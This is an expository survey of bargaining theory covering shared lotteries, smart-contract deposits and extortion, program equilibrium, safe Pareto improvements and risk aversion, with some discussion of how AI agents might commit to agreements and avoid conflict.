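Clifton lists the inability to commit and the inability to randomise as separate causes of conflict. Kalai and colleagues had shown that agents with both abilities can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Two agents fighting over a holy site need both abilities, because they have to agree on a draw and then stick to the result.

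Advanced AI systems may be better than states at binding themselves. They could let each other read their programs, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But Clifton notes that AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can do either. Even a system that could build a more transparent successor might not want to take the time while a rival was catching up.

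### Disagreement about the odds

One proposal is that two AI systems on the verge of war should agree on a procedure that predicts who would win, such as a simulated war, and commit in advance to accepting its result. This adds a binding commitment to Powell's lottery. Critics reply that two systems may know so little about each other that they would rather fight than bargain. In that case, they may also refuse to commit to exchanging information and then bargaining.

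Powell's argument assumes that both sides agree on the odds of winning a war. Suppose instead that each state in Fearon's example thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects $70 − $20 = $50 from war, so the only lottery both would accept is an even one. If each thinks its chance is 80%, it expects $60, and no lottery over $100 can give both that much.

Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information would agree on the odds, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. Telling the other side may not work, because each state has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. Disclosing the evidence could also be dangerous if, for example, it reveals how a secret weapon works.

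Clifton's answer is conditional disclosure, in which one side reveals its strength and secret technology only if the other has committed not to exploit what it learns. The two then hold a lottery in which each side's odds match its chance of winning the war. Alternatively, each agent could let a copy of itself inspect a copy of the other, and the copies would report back only what the agents need to reach a bargain. Clifton cites a 2022 result by DiGiovanni and Clifton that agents who can disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium.

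Conditional disclosure has its own problems. Admitting to a secret advantage already reveals some information, and the advantage might be a method of cheating on commitments. Clifton adds that a very complex agent may have no practical way to prove how willing it is to fight.

### Deposits in a smart contract

Hubáček and Yeo have a method for two players who can't trust each other to honour a draw. Each player deposits money in a smart contract and forfeits it by cheating. The contract has no direct access to the game, which may take place away from the blockchain, so it has to rely on what the players report. A program that holds deposits for two countries, for example, can't directly check which of them is occupying a holy site.

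The protocol has four steps:

1. The players agree on a lottery over pairs of actions, and each pays a deposit into the contract.
2. At an agreed time, the contract draws one pair, using a randomness beacon, and publishes it.
3. The players play the game.
4. Each player sends the contract one bit, and both do so at the same time. A 1 confirms that the other player followed the draw, and a 0 reports that they didn't. The contract returns a player's deposit if the other player sent a 1, and destroys it if the other sent a 0.

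A common alternative is to destroy both deposits whenever someone complains. Hubáček and Yeo reject this because victims of cheating would lose their own deposits by reporting it, so nobody would report anything.

With payoffs measured in coins, player i's deposit is

dᵢ = (i's highest payoff in the whole game) − (i's lowest payoff under any pair the lottery can pick) + 1.

An agent that ignores the draw can get at most the highest payoff in the game, and it then loses its deposit. At best, that leaves it with one coin less than the worst result the draw could have given it, so obeying is always better.

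These deposits can enforce draws that would otherwise fail, such as the coin toss that picks who defects alone in Aumann's prisoner's dilemma. Each player puts down 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 coins. The player chosen to cooperate gets 0 by obeying. Defecting would earn that player 1 coin from the game but forfeit the 7-coin deposit, for a total of −6.

Deposits can be expensive. If the winner gets a prize worth V coins and the loser gets nothing, each player has to put down V + 1 coins, so two agents bargaining over a house would each need enough cash to buy it.

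### Renegotiating after the draw

Deposits of this size stop either player from cheating alone, whichever pairs of actions the lottery includes, but the players might agree to cheat together. Suppose that a lottery in Chicken picks the crash, which gives both drivers 0. They could both chicken out instead and get 6 each, and each could falsely confirm that the other had obeyed the lottery. The contract has no way to detect this, so it would return both deposits.

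Hubáček and Yeo therefore allow only Pareto optimal pairs of actions. If the lottery picks the pair that pays 7 and 2, the driver who is due 2 would like to switch to 6 each, but the other would lose a coin, so has no reason to agree. Their Theorem 1 covers any two-player game that can be written as a table of payoffs, and any lottery over its Pareto optimal pairs. It shows that following the draw and reporting honestly is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every stage of the game onwards. The plan is also safe from renegotiation, because the players can't find another plan that is better for one, no worse for the other and itself safe from later renegotiation.

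A lottery over Pareto optimal pairs can still be a poor choice. In Chicken, for example, an even draw over who dares gives each driver less on average than the 6 both could get for certain. Hubáček and Yeo expect rational players to avoid such lotteries, but the theorem doesn't cover how players choose a lottery.

In Hubáček and Yeo's example from Chicken, the lottery always picks the outcome in which both drivers chicken out and get 6. Each driver deposits 10 coins. A driver who dares instead gets 7 from the game and loses the deposit, for a total of −3, while the other driver gets 2. Their formula requires a deposit of only 7 − 6 + 1 = 2 coins, which would leave the cheat with 5 instead of the 6 he would get by complying. With a deposit of 10, an honest player risks losing more if the other sends a false report.

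### Why would the players report honestly?

Each player's report, a 0 or a 1, affects only the other player's deposit. Neither player can gain or lose by changing their own report, so every combination of reports is a Nash equilibrium of the final stage. In one equilibrium, each player destroys the other's deposit even though both obeyed the draw. In another, each reports that the other obeyed no matter what happened, and if the players expect this, the deposits don't deter either of them from ignoring the draw.

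The proof of Theorem 1 selects the equilibrium in which both players report honestly. The theorem therefore shows that honest reporting is consistent with self-interest, but self-interest alone gives the players no reason to prefer that equilibrium. Hubáček and Yeo suggest that a reputation system could give them a reason, since a player known to have sent false reports would find fewer partners. That reason is weak for agents that will never meet again and whose records nobody will check.

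The protection against renegotiation has a related gap. Hubáček and Yeo's definition considers only new plans that the players might make while both have kept to the protocol. If one player has already cheated and the victim sends a 1 anyway, the cheat recovers the deposit and the victim is no worse off. This change would be a successful renegotiation under the definition if the definition applied at that point, so a cheat who asked for forgiveness might get it.

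The two reports also have to be simultaneous, because a player who confirms first gives up all control over the other's deposit while their own is still at risk. Hubáček and Yeo propose that each player encrypt their report and lock the key inside a puzzle. Like a verifiable delay function, the puzzle takes a long time to solve, so neither player can read the other's report before the deadline. If the players don't send their keys afterwards, the contract can solve both puzzles itself. That takes a lot of computation for a smart contract, but the players have a reason to send their keys promptly, since their deposits stay locked until the contract has both reports. The puzzles are secure only if factoring is hard.

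### Extortion

After the game, each player controls the other's 10-coin deposit and could threaten to destroy it unless the other pays, say, 2 coins. This threat is not very convincing by itself, because the victim could pay and still lose the deposit.

A second smart contract makes the threat believable. The extortioner locks up more money than they are demanding, say 3 coins, and the contract returns it only if they do exactly what they announced. They would lose more by breaking their word than they could gain from the payment, so the victim can expect to get the deposit back after paying. Clifton warns more generally that making commitments more credible can help agents keep the peace but can also encourage them to make threats.

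The victim can retaliate in the same way. The extortioner can't recover the locked money until the victim responds to the demand, so the victim can refuse to respond unless paid, and can make the refusal believable by locking up money in a contract of their own. Hubáček and Yeo show that a victim with at least as much money as the extortioner can match every demand until the extortioner has nothing left to lock up. The extortioner then has to give in, and the victim recovers the deposit without losing anything.

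If the extortioner has even slightly more money, the victim can't keep up and pays immediately. By Hubáček and Yeo's formula, the extortioner can then demand just under half of their own funds. If going to court would cost the victim less than that, the extortioner can demand only up to the legal fees, because the victim would sue rather than pay more.

To apply this to their protocol, Hubáček and Yeo assume that the players start with only enough money for their deposits and receive only the payoffs of the game, so the player who does better in the game ends up richer. Proposition 1 states that the protocol is safe from extortion by smart contract if every pair of actions in the lottery is Pareto optimal and gives both players the same payoff. Proposition 2 states that it is unsafe if any pair gives them different payoffs.

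This seriously limits bargainers who want to draw lots. If two Pareto optimal outcomes each pay both players equally, they must pay the same amount, since otherwise one would be better for both. A lottery that meets the condition in Proposition 1 therefore never decides who gets more. In Chicken, it can only pick the outcome that pays 6 each, and in the insist-or-yield game no outcome qualifies. A draw for an indivisible prize always leaves one player richer, and the winner can then try to extort the loser.

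Suppose a lottery in Chicken gives one driver 7 coins and the other 2. Half of the winner's funds is 3.5 coins, but in Hubáček and Yeo's model an extortioner can't demand more than the victim has. So the loser could have to hand over both coins, unless going to court would be cheaper.

The legal limit also assumes that everyone has a verified identity, so that the extortioner can't deny having made the threat, and that a court can order the return of the deposit and fine the extortioner. Hubáček and Yeo don't think that software could do the court's job, because a contract used for extortion is valid code and can look like an ordinary financial product. Extortion yields almost nothing if suing is nearly free, but high legal fees leave the victim with little protection.

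Software agents may have trouble meeting the requirement for verified identities. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, consider identity checks an impractical safeguard against collusion among such agents, because one operator can easily take on many identities. The assumption about money may also fail, because an agent with outside funds could extort a poorer one even after a game that paid both equally.

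Sun and colleagues add that catching and penalising cheats works badly as a deterrent when cheating can occasionally bring an enormous gain. Hubáček and Yeo's formula deals with this by basing the deposit on the highest payoff in the game, but the players have to know what that is. If they overlook a rare opportunity, the deposit may be far too small to deter an agent that finds it. Sun and colleagues report that exploits of lopsided payoffs in real commitment systems have caused losses of $20 million.

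## What does shared randomness add when agents can read each other's programs?

Players may not need deposits if programs make their moves for them. A program follows its code whether or not its owner likes the result of the draw. If the programs can also read each other, each owner can write one that cooperates only with a program that will do the same.

### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player can do better by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz (2004) developed the concept in *Program Equilibrium* from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

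The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example. Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". The programs match, so both cooperate. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2 in Aumann's version of the game.

Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and the players could produce it by randomising independently. Each of his programs uses its own random numbers, so they can't base their choices on the same coin toss.

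Kalai and colleagues' fight-or-relinquish game shows how much this matters:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to fight, and a mediator's advice cannot get them more than 2 each. Tennenholtz's programs can raise each player's expected payoff to 3⅛ by each fighting with probability 62.5%. This is the most that independent randomising can give both players equally, but both programs still fight at once 39% of the time, and both relinquish 14% of the time. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would prevent both outcomes and give each player an expected payoff of 5.

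### Putting the lottery in the program

Kalai and colleagues' commitment folk theorem shows that this coin toss is possible. Folk theorems show that a wide range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium. In this one, each player chooses a commitment device, which binds them to an action that can depend on the other player's device. The device can be a program, a lawyer with fixed instructions, or a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices.

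Conditional commitments can be circular. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a commitment device respond only to the other device, not to the action the other device takes.

The devices in their proof have three parts:

1. a lottery over pairs of actions
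2. a number between 0 and 1
3. a fallback action.

The players choose their devices at the same time. If both devices name the same lottery, the fractional part of the sum of their numbers determines the outcome. If they name different lotteries, each plays its fallback.

Suppose both players name an even lottery between (fight, relinquish) and (relinquish, fight), with "fight" as the fallback. If their numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the fractional part is 0.33. That is below 0.5, so the devices play the first pair, in which player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes.

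Neither player can gain by changing their device. Choosing a different number doesn't help, because the lottery is jointly controlled and the other player's number is random. Naming a different lottery, or none, triggers the other player's fallback, which is to fight, and against a fighting opponent a player can get at most 2 instead of an expected 5. Changing only the fallback has no effect while the lotteries match.

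The player who loses the draw gets 0 and would rather fight and get 2, but by then the device is binding. The agreement therefore only has to be individually rational before the draw. In this game, any lottery that gives each player between a 20% and an 80% chance of being the one who fights meets that condition.

Kalai and colleagues proved that the same set of devices works for every individually rational lottery in any two-player game with finitely many actions. The method extends to more players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate their actions. Covering every possible probability takes infinitely many devices, except in a narrow class of games. A finite set is enough if the players need only whole-percentage probabilities.

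### Keeping the fallback hidden

Transparency can weaken a threat. Kalai and colleagues show this with a second game, in which each player can fight in two styles. When both fight, player 2 wants to copy player 1's style and player 1 wants to be different:

| | Player 2: style A | Player 2: style B | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
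| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 can hold player 2 to a payoff of 2 by choosing between the styles with equal probability. Kalai and colleagues' devices can't randomise, so player 1 has to choose a style by tossing a coin beforehand, then submit a device with that style as its fallback. If player 2's device could respond to the fallback, it would copy the style and get 3. The threat would then be too weak to support a lottery that gave player 2 less than 3. Kalai and colleagues therefore allow a device to respond to the lottery that the other device specifies, but not to its fallback.

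With these devices, each player can again expect 5. With Tennenholtz's programs, the most that both can expect is again 3⅛, even though his programs are more flexible and can randomise as they run. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to when the players randomise. Tennenholtz considers players who each choose a program without randomising, so all the randomness arises separately inside each program as it runs. In the commitment folk theorem, each player chooses a random number beforehand and writes it into their device, and the outcome depends on both numbers. The players therefore need no outside source of shared randomness, as long as neither sees the other's number before choosing.

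### Programs that run each other

Programs that look for an exact match are fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if two people write slightly different versions of the cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma, they will defect against each other. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other programs' code.

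Another option is to run the other program and see what it does. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. This is similar to tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability ε at each step. If ε is 0.1, the chain has nine simulations on average.

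This doesn't work with three players if each program has to simulate both of the others, because the number of simulations can double at every step. With ε = 0.1, the programs would finish only about 11% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program looks for the first number below ε, and its position determines how many levels of simulation to run. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the sequence starts 0.71, 0.35, 0.90, 0.08. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.2, so the depth is 3. Each program then runs all the programs, including a copy of itself, on shortened versions of the sequence:

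- On the sequence that starts at 0.08, the depth is 0, so the programs act immediately.
- On the sequence that starts at 0.90, the depth is 1, so they first look at what everyone did at depth 0.
- On the sequence that starts at 0.35, the depth is 2, so they first look at what everyone did at depths 0 and 1.

Every simulation is shallower than the one that started it, so the process must end. A program can't tell whether it is running for real or inside a deeper simulation. This puts it in the same position as a player in a repeated game that may end after any round, so it can use the same kinds of strategies, such as cooperating until somebody defects. The number of simulations still grows very quickly with depth, but most are duplicates, so the programs can save time by storing and reusing results.

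A program could also use private random numbers, in which case its simulated actions might not match its real one. When a simulated program does this, the simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action, and the other programs can punish it as they would a defection.

Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for these programs. With a shared random sequence, the programs can reach any payoffs that a lottery over outcomes could provide, as long as every player gets strictly more than the individually rational minimum.

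The players could create the shared sequence themselves by including a random string of bits, or seed, in each program. The programs would combine the seeds to generate the sequence. This is another jointly controlled lottery. But a finite seed can produce only a limited number of sequences, so there is a maximum depth. A program that detected it had reached that depth could infer that it wasn't in a simulation and defect safely. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make this too hard to exploit, but leave the question for future work.

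### Three pirates

One of Cooper and colleagues' examples involves three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, they get 10 each.
- Pirates who defect try to run off with the gold. Up to two of them, in numerical order, get 14 each, and everybody else gets nothing.
- If two or more pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does.
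- A single lawyer can't stop a defector. If nobody defects, the pirate who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

All three are willing to cooperate, but each could gain 4 by defecting alone. Suppose their programs cooperate if everyone has cooperated at every shallower depth, and otherwise hire lawyers. Pirate 1 might submit a program that defects only at depth 3. If the real depth is 3, the other programs have checked only depths 0 to 2, so they cooperate and pirate 1 gains 4. If the real depth is greater, they have both detected the defection, so they hire lawyers and pirate 1 loses 1. Once the sequence reaches depth 3, it stops there with probability ε. With ε = 0.2, pirate 1's expected gain is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. With a smaller ε, pirate 1 would lose money on average by deviating.

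Now suppose each program has its own random sequence. The depths are independent, so one pirate may see a defection that another misses, and a single lawyer is useless. Cooper and colleagues proved that in this case no programs that rely on simulation can sustain full cooperation, under a mild condition that rules out programs that run forever in response to certain actions by another program.

For the pirates' proof, let d be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least 75% of the time, and suppose that pirate 1 defects whenever the program gets that deep. The others can't deter this by defecting too, because pirate 1 would still get 14 at least 75% of the time, for an average of at least 10.5, so they have to hire lawyers. Even if pirate 3 always does so, pirate 1 profits unless pirate 2 also notices the defection at least 75% of the time. Pirate 2's program must reach depth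 d + 1 to notice it.

But pirate 2 could then defect whenever its own program gets that deep. By the same argument, pirate 1's program would have to reach depth d + 2 at least 75% of the time to deter this, which is impossible because d is the greatest depth it reaches that often.

The pirates only want to cooperate every time, so the agreement that fails here doesn't involve a lottery. Tennenholtz's programs could achieve it without shared randomness by checking that their code matches exactly. But programs that simulate each other need the shared sequence so that they all detect a defection together.

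Private randomness is enough in some other games. In one of Cooper and colleagues' two-player examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending it doubles the money to $6, and player 2 can then return $4 or keep everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulated program returns the $4. Player 2 could submit a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. It would pass the test 75% of the time and then keep an average of $3, for an expected $2.25 instead of the $2 from always returning the $4. If player 1's program simulates it twice and sends the money only if it returns the $4 both times, player 2 can't raise its expected payoff above $2 by sometimes keeping everything.

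The programs also don't need a shared sequence if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each of which depends on only one player's action. Correlation between the players' actions then doesn't affect expected payoffs. For other games, Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which payoffs simulation-based programs can reach without shared randomness.

### Choosing among lotteries

Folk theorems show that players can enforce many agreements, but they don't show which one players will choose. In the fight-or-relinquish game, every lottery that gives each player between a 20% and an 80% chance of fighting alone is an equilibrium if both name it. If player 1 names a 70:30 lottery and player 2 names a 50:50 lottery, both fall back to fighting and get a payoff of 2 each.

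Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts. A sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the buyer and seller are fairly likely to choose the same contract if the two can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding.

Talking may not be enough if the players disagree about what would happen without a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that in Chicken, each driver may expect to dare while the other swerves. Neither would then see a coin toss as an improvement. In the insist-or-yield game, the expected payoff from insisting is 3 times the probability that the other player yields. A player who thinks this probability is above 5/6 expects more than the 2.5 a fair coin would give, and so rejects the coin. Asking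 the players what they expect might not help, since each has a reason to claim to be confident of winning.

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement, a change to the players' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however the original game would have gone. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, agents can therefore benefit from one without agreeing on what a fair deal would be. The agenda gives the example of a simulated war, which is a safe Pareto improvement provided that the agents bargain as before and simulate the war only if the talks fail.

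Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on a version of Chicken. Player 2 has an extra action, "concede", which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it in the original game, because swerving is always better. Before playing, the two commit to a new procedure in which each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the two words determine what they actually do. They can also transfer payoffs to each other:

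| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| 1 writes "dare", 2 writes "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 3 |
| 1 writes "swerve", 2 writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 4 |

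Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will therefore write down whatever they would have done in the original game. If they do, no result is worse for either player than the one it replaces, even if the players disagree about which result is most likely.

The new procedure still includes some crashes because, if the players agreed never to crash, daring would be less risky and both might do it more often. The lottery makes a clash less harmful by exactly the amount that leaves the players' incentives unchanged.

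### A guaranteed minimum

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's players have to commit to the new procedure together. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players who choose their programs separately would also allow for improvements. Each player submits the program that seems best given their beliefs about the other's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the programs can clash, as the two assistants did over a meeting time.

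DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a renegotiation step:

1. The programs work out what they would do by default.
2. Each lists other outcomes that it would accept, none of them worse for either player than the default. The list can depend on the other player's program.
3. If the lists overlap, a rule that both programs use picks one of the shared outcomes, and never one that another shared outcome would improve on for both players. If the lists don't overlap, the programs play their defaults.

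If each program could name only one replacement, the players would again have to pick the same one. Letting each program list several makes it easier to find one in common.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, players expect to do no worse by using lists that together guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is their payoff from the Pareto optimal outcome they like least. In the meeting example, it is 1 for each principal, which they can get by meeting in the third slot. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise the result as showing that agents who are transparent enough to each other have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures.

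In the insist-or-yield game, the minimum is 2. Suppose both programs insist by default, so nobody gets the item. Player 1 can add to its list every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 2 and player 1 at least 2, and player 2 can do the reverse. Both lists then contain the outcome that gives each player 2.

No single pair of actions produces those payoffs, so the players need a shared random draw. They could toss the fair coin 80% of the time and leave the item unallocated the other 20%. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume a continuous range of outcomes, which they note is available to players who can randomise together.

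Player 1 has a reason not to list the fair coin, which gives each player 2.5. Player 1 may hope that player 2 will accept player 1's preferred deal, which pays 3 and 2. But if player 2 knows that player 1 would also accept the coin, player 2 has a reason to refuse that deal and hold out for 2.5. Outcomes that give player 2 exactly 2 don't create this incentive, because player 2 would get 2 from player 1's preferred deal anyway.

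The guarantee doesn't help in the fight-or-relinquish game. Each player's least preferred Pareto optimal outcome is to relinquish while the other fights, which gives them 0, but two players who name different lotteries and end up fighting already get 2 each. The guarantee helps only if the less favoured side of a deal does better than it would in a conflict.

The proof requires each program to read the other exactly and recognise whether it includes the renegotiation step. Both players also have to know each other's payoffs. Their beliefs must satisfy two further conditions:

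- They expect no punishment for offering to renegotiate. If one program offers and the other doesn't, the second acts as it would have done without the offer.
- They expect that if they add the outcomes described above to their list, the other player's list will stay the same or gain some of those outcomes.

Under these assumptions, adding these outcomes can't lower a player's expected payoff, but it may not raise it. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore also assume that indifferent players include them. When the overlap gains outcomes that both players like at least as much as the one that would otherwise have been picked, the rule for picking an outcome must not leave either player worse off. The players must use the same rule, but they don't need to bargain over it, since they can get the same result under any rule by changing their lists.

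DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that further rounds of renegotiation don't guarantee a higher minimum in bargaining games like these. Suppose each player expects the other to give way almost completely by the last round. Both then offer only tiny concessions, so each round leaves them slightly better off, but they finish barely above the minimum. In the insist-or-yield game, they could end up with little more than 2 each, whereas naming the same fair coin would have given them 2.5 each.

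## Do risk-averse agents accept lotteries?

In the insist-or-yield game, an average payoff of 2.5 from a coin toss is by definition better than a certain payoff of 2, because the payoffs are utilities, which under Nash's theory already account for how a player feels about risk. But agents actually win money or goods, and whether they want to draw lots for these depends on how they convert them into utility.

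An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a certain sum to any gamble that pays the same sum on average. Under expected utility, this means its utility function is concave, so each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. For example, if an agent's utility function is u(x) = √x, a coin toss for £100 has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. The toss's certainty equivalent is £25, because √25 is also 5. A risk-neutral agent, whose utility rises in a straight line with money, would value the toss at £50.

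### Prizes that can and can't be divided

If two agents share £100 and each one's utility is the square root of the money they receive, taking £50 each gives them a utility of about 7.07, while tossing a fair coin for the whole amount gives them an expected utility of 5, so neither wants to toss. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, note that Nash's solution gives two risk-averse bargainers a guaranteed division even if they are free to agree on a lottery. For two bargainers who like risk, it selects a fair coin toss for the whole sum, however much or little each likes risk.

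Now suppose the prize is a painting worth £100 to each agent, and neither has money to compensate the other. A coin toss gives each a utility of 5, and no other way of treating them equally gives them more. Risk aversion makes no difference here because the only possible results are winning and losing, so every agent that wants the painting prefers a higher chance of getting it.

Risk aversion does matter if the agents can sell the painting to someone else and split the money. Two risk-neutral agents would sell only for more than £100. Two square-root agents would give up almost half the painting's value to avoid a lottery. They would accept any price above £50, because each prefers more than £25 for certain to an even chance of winning the painting.

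Risk-averse agents can also have more reason to draw lots if the alternative is a worse gamble. Suppose the insist-or-yield game pays in pounds and both agents have square-root utility. Each values a fair coin toss as much as a guaranteed £2.47, just under its average payout of £2.50. If they randomise independently instead, each insists about 55% of the time and values the result at only £0.61. Risk-neutral agents would value independent play at £1.20.

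### Who gains from being risk-averse?

Risk aversion can also affect which deal the agents reach. One agent is more risk-averse than another if its utility function is a concave transformation of the other's. For example, an agent with utility √x is more risk-averse than one with utility x. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when the possible agreements involve no risk, a bargainer does better under Nash's solution against a more risk-averse opponent. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) traces this result to the fear that negotiations will break down.

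Suppose a risk-neutral agent and an agent whose utility is the square root of its money are dividing £100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. At an even split, the risk-neutral agent would accept about a 2% risk of losing the deal to get £1 more, because £1 is 2% of £50. The square-root agent would accept only about a 1% risk, because an extra £1 raises its utility by about 1%. Nash's solution is the split at which both would accept the same risk for another pound. The risk-neutral agent gets £66.67 and the other gets £33.33, and each would accept a risk of about 1.5%.

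The agreed split depends on the bargainers' attitudes to risk even though the split is certain, which Volij and Winter find hard to interpret. Alvin Roth explained it by "strategic risk", which comes from each side's uncertainty about what the other will do. But Volij and Winter point out that Nash's model doesn't include the probability that talks will fail.

The result is also fragile. Rausser and Simon proved that for almost any bargainer, there is a tougher one who is more averse to every gamble except those that risk a breakdown or something nearly as bad. Suppose a firm needs some deal to survive, so it values any deal at 100 points plus one point per pound. It is risk-neutral about the size of the deal but strongly averse to the risk of getting none. Against this firm, the square-root agent gets £66.67 of the £100, even though only the agent is averse to gambling over the amount.

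Results from other bargaining models are mixed. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, studies two parties who make incompatible demands and wait for each other to concede while the potential gains shrink. More risk-averse people concede earlier. When potential opponents become more risk-averse, a person gains if everyone belongs to one population but loses if the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. In equilibrium, each side concedes just fast enough to keep the other willing to wait, and more risk-averse opponents will keep waiting only if the other side concedes faster. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* identifies cases where risk aversion raises a bargainer's own payoff when two players take turns making offers.

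### When a deal can make someone worse off

A lottery can leave its loser worse off than if there had been no agreement. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can be an advantage in such cases. A more risk-averse player needs better terms to accept the risk of losing, and Nash's solution provides them.

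A simple example, not from their paper, is two collectors who each own one of a pair of vases. A single vase is worth £25 to its owner, and the pair is worth £100 to either collector. They have no cash, so they consider drawing lots for the pair. If both are risk-neutral, each will accept any chance of winning above 25%, and Nash's solution is a fair coin. If the first collector instead has square-root utility, keeping one vase has a utility of 5 and winning the pair has a utility of 10, so this collector needs at least a 50% chance of winning. The second will still accept as little as 25%, which leaves the first with at most 75%. Nash's solution is halfway between these limits, giving the first collector a 62.5% chance of winning.

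The better odds only partly make up for the first collector's dislike of risk. To this collector, a 62.5% chance of £100 is worth the same as a guaranteed £39, while a risk-neutral collector would value a fair toss at £50. The second collector is clearly worse off, because their chance of winning falls from 50% to 37.5%.

Risk aversion hurts a player in the insist-or-yield game, where the loser of the draw still does better than with no deal. Suppose the game pays in pounds, player 1 has square-root utility and player 2 is risk-neutral. Player 1 gets a utility of 1.41 from losing and 1.73 from winning, so having a deal matters far more to player 1 than winning the draw. Nash's solution therefore gives player 2 the item every time. With the painting, losing the draw is exactly as bad as having no deal, so risk aversion doesn't affect the odds.

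In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) tested these predictions in three experiments. The results supported both the general rule and the exception for deals that could turn out worse than disagreement, but the effects of risk aversion may be fairly small for the sums involved.

In a later experiment, only one of the two bargainers bore the risk. In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) had pairs of students negotiate for four minutes over a sum that averaged €20. One player would receive a fixed payment, and the other would get whatever was left once a random draw had set the actual sum. The players who bore the risk negotiated a premium for it, and the premium grew with the risk. For some, it was large enough to leave them better off than when they bargained over a guaranteed €20.

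The less risk-averse of these players gained the most from facing risk, although theory predicts that the most risk-averse would. Embrey and colleagues suggest that partners couldn't see how much a player disliked risk, and so paid what an average person would need as compensation. Risk also made agreement harder. Pairs failed to agree nearly 20% of the time when the sum would be either €12 or €28, compared with 4% when it was certain. The two sides may have had different ideas of fairness, with one wanting an equal split of the average and the other wanting compensation for the risk.

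People may also give up some of the potential gains to reach a compromise. Bone reports an experiment at the University of York in which pairs of people bargained over their odds of winning a single prize in a draw. They often agreed on a compromise that Nash's theory rules out, which could mean that they gave up more than was rational to reach an agreement.

### Betting on the draw

All these examples assume that both sides agree on the odds of the draw. Forges and Ray explain that in Aumann's 1974 paper, an event counts as objective only if every player gives it the same probability. Players usually agree on the odds of a coin toss but may disagree on those of a horse race.

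Suppose the players of the insist-or-yield game, with payoffs again in utilities, let a horse race decide who gets the item. Player 1 gets it if a horse called Red wins, and player 2 gets it otherwise. Player 1 thinks Red has an 80% chance of winning, and player 2 thinks it has a 20% chance. Each therefore expects 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 and prefers the race to a fair coin. They will also honour the result, since either outcome is a Nash equilibrium. However, their expected payoffs add up to 5.6, while their actual payoffs will add up to only 5.

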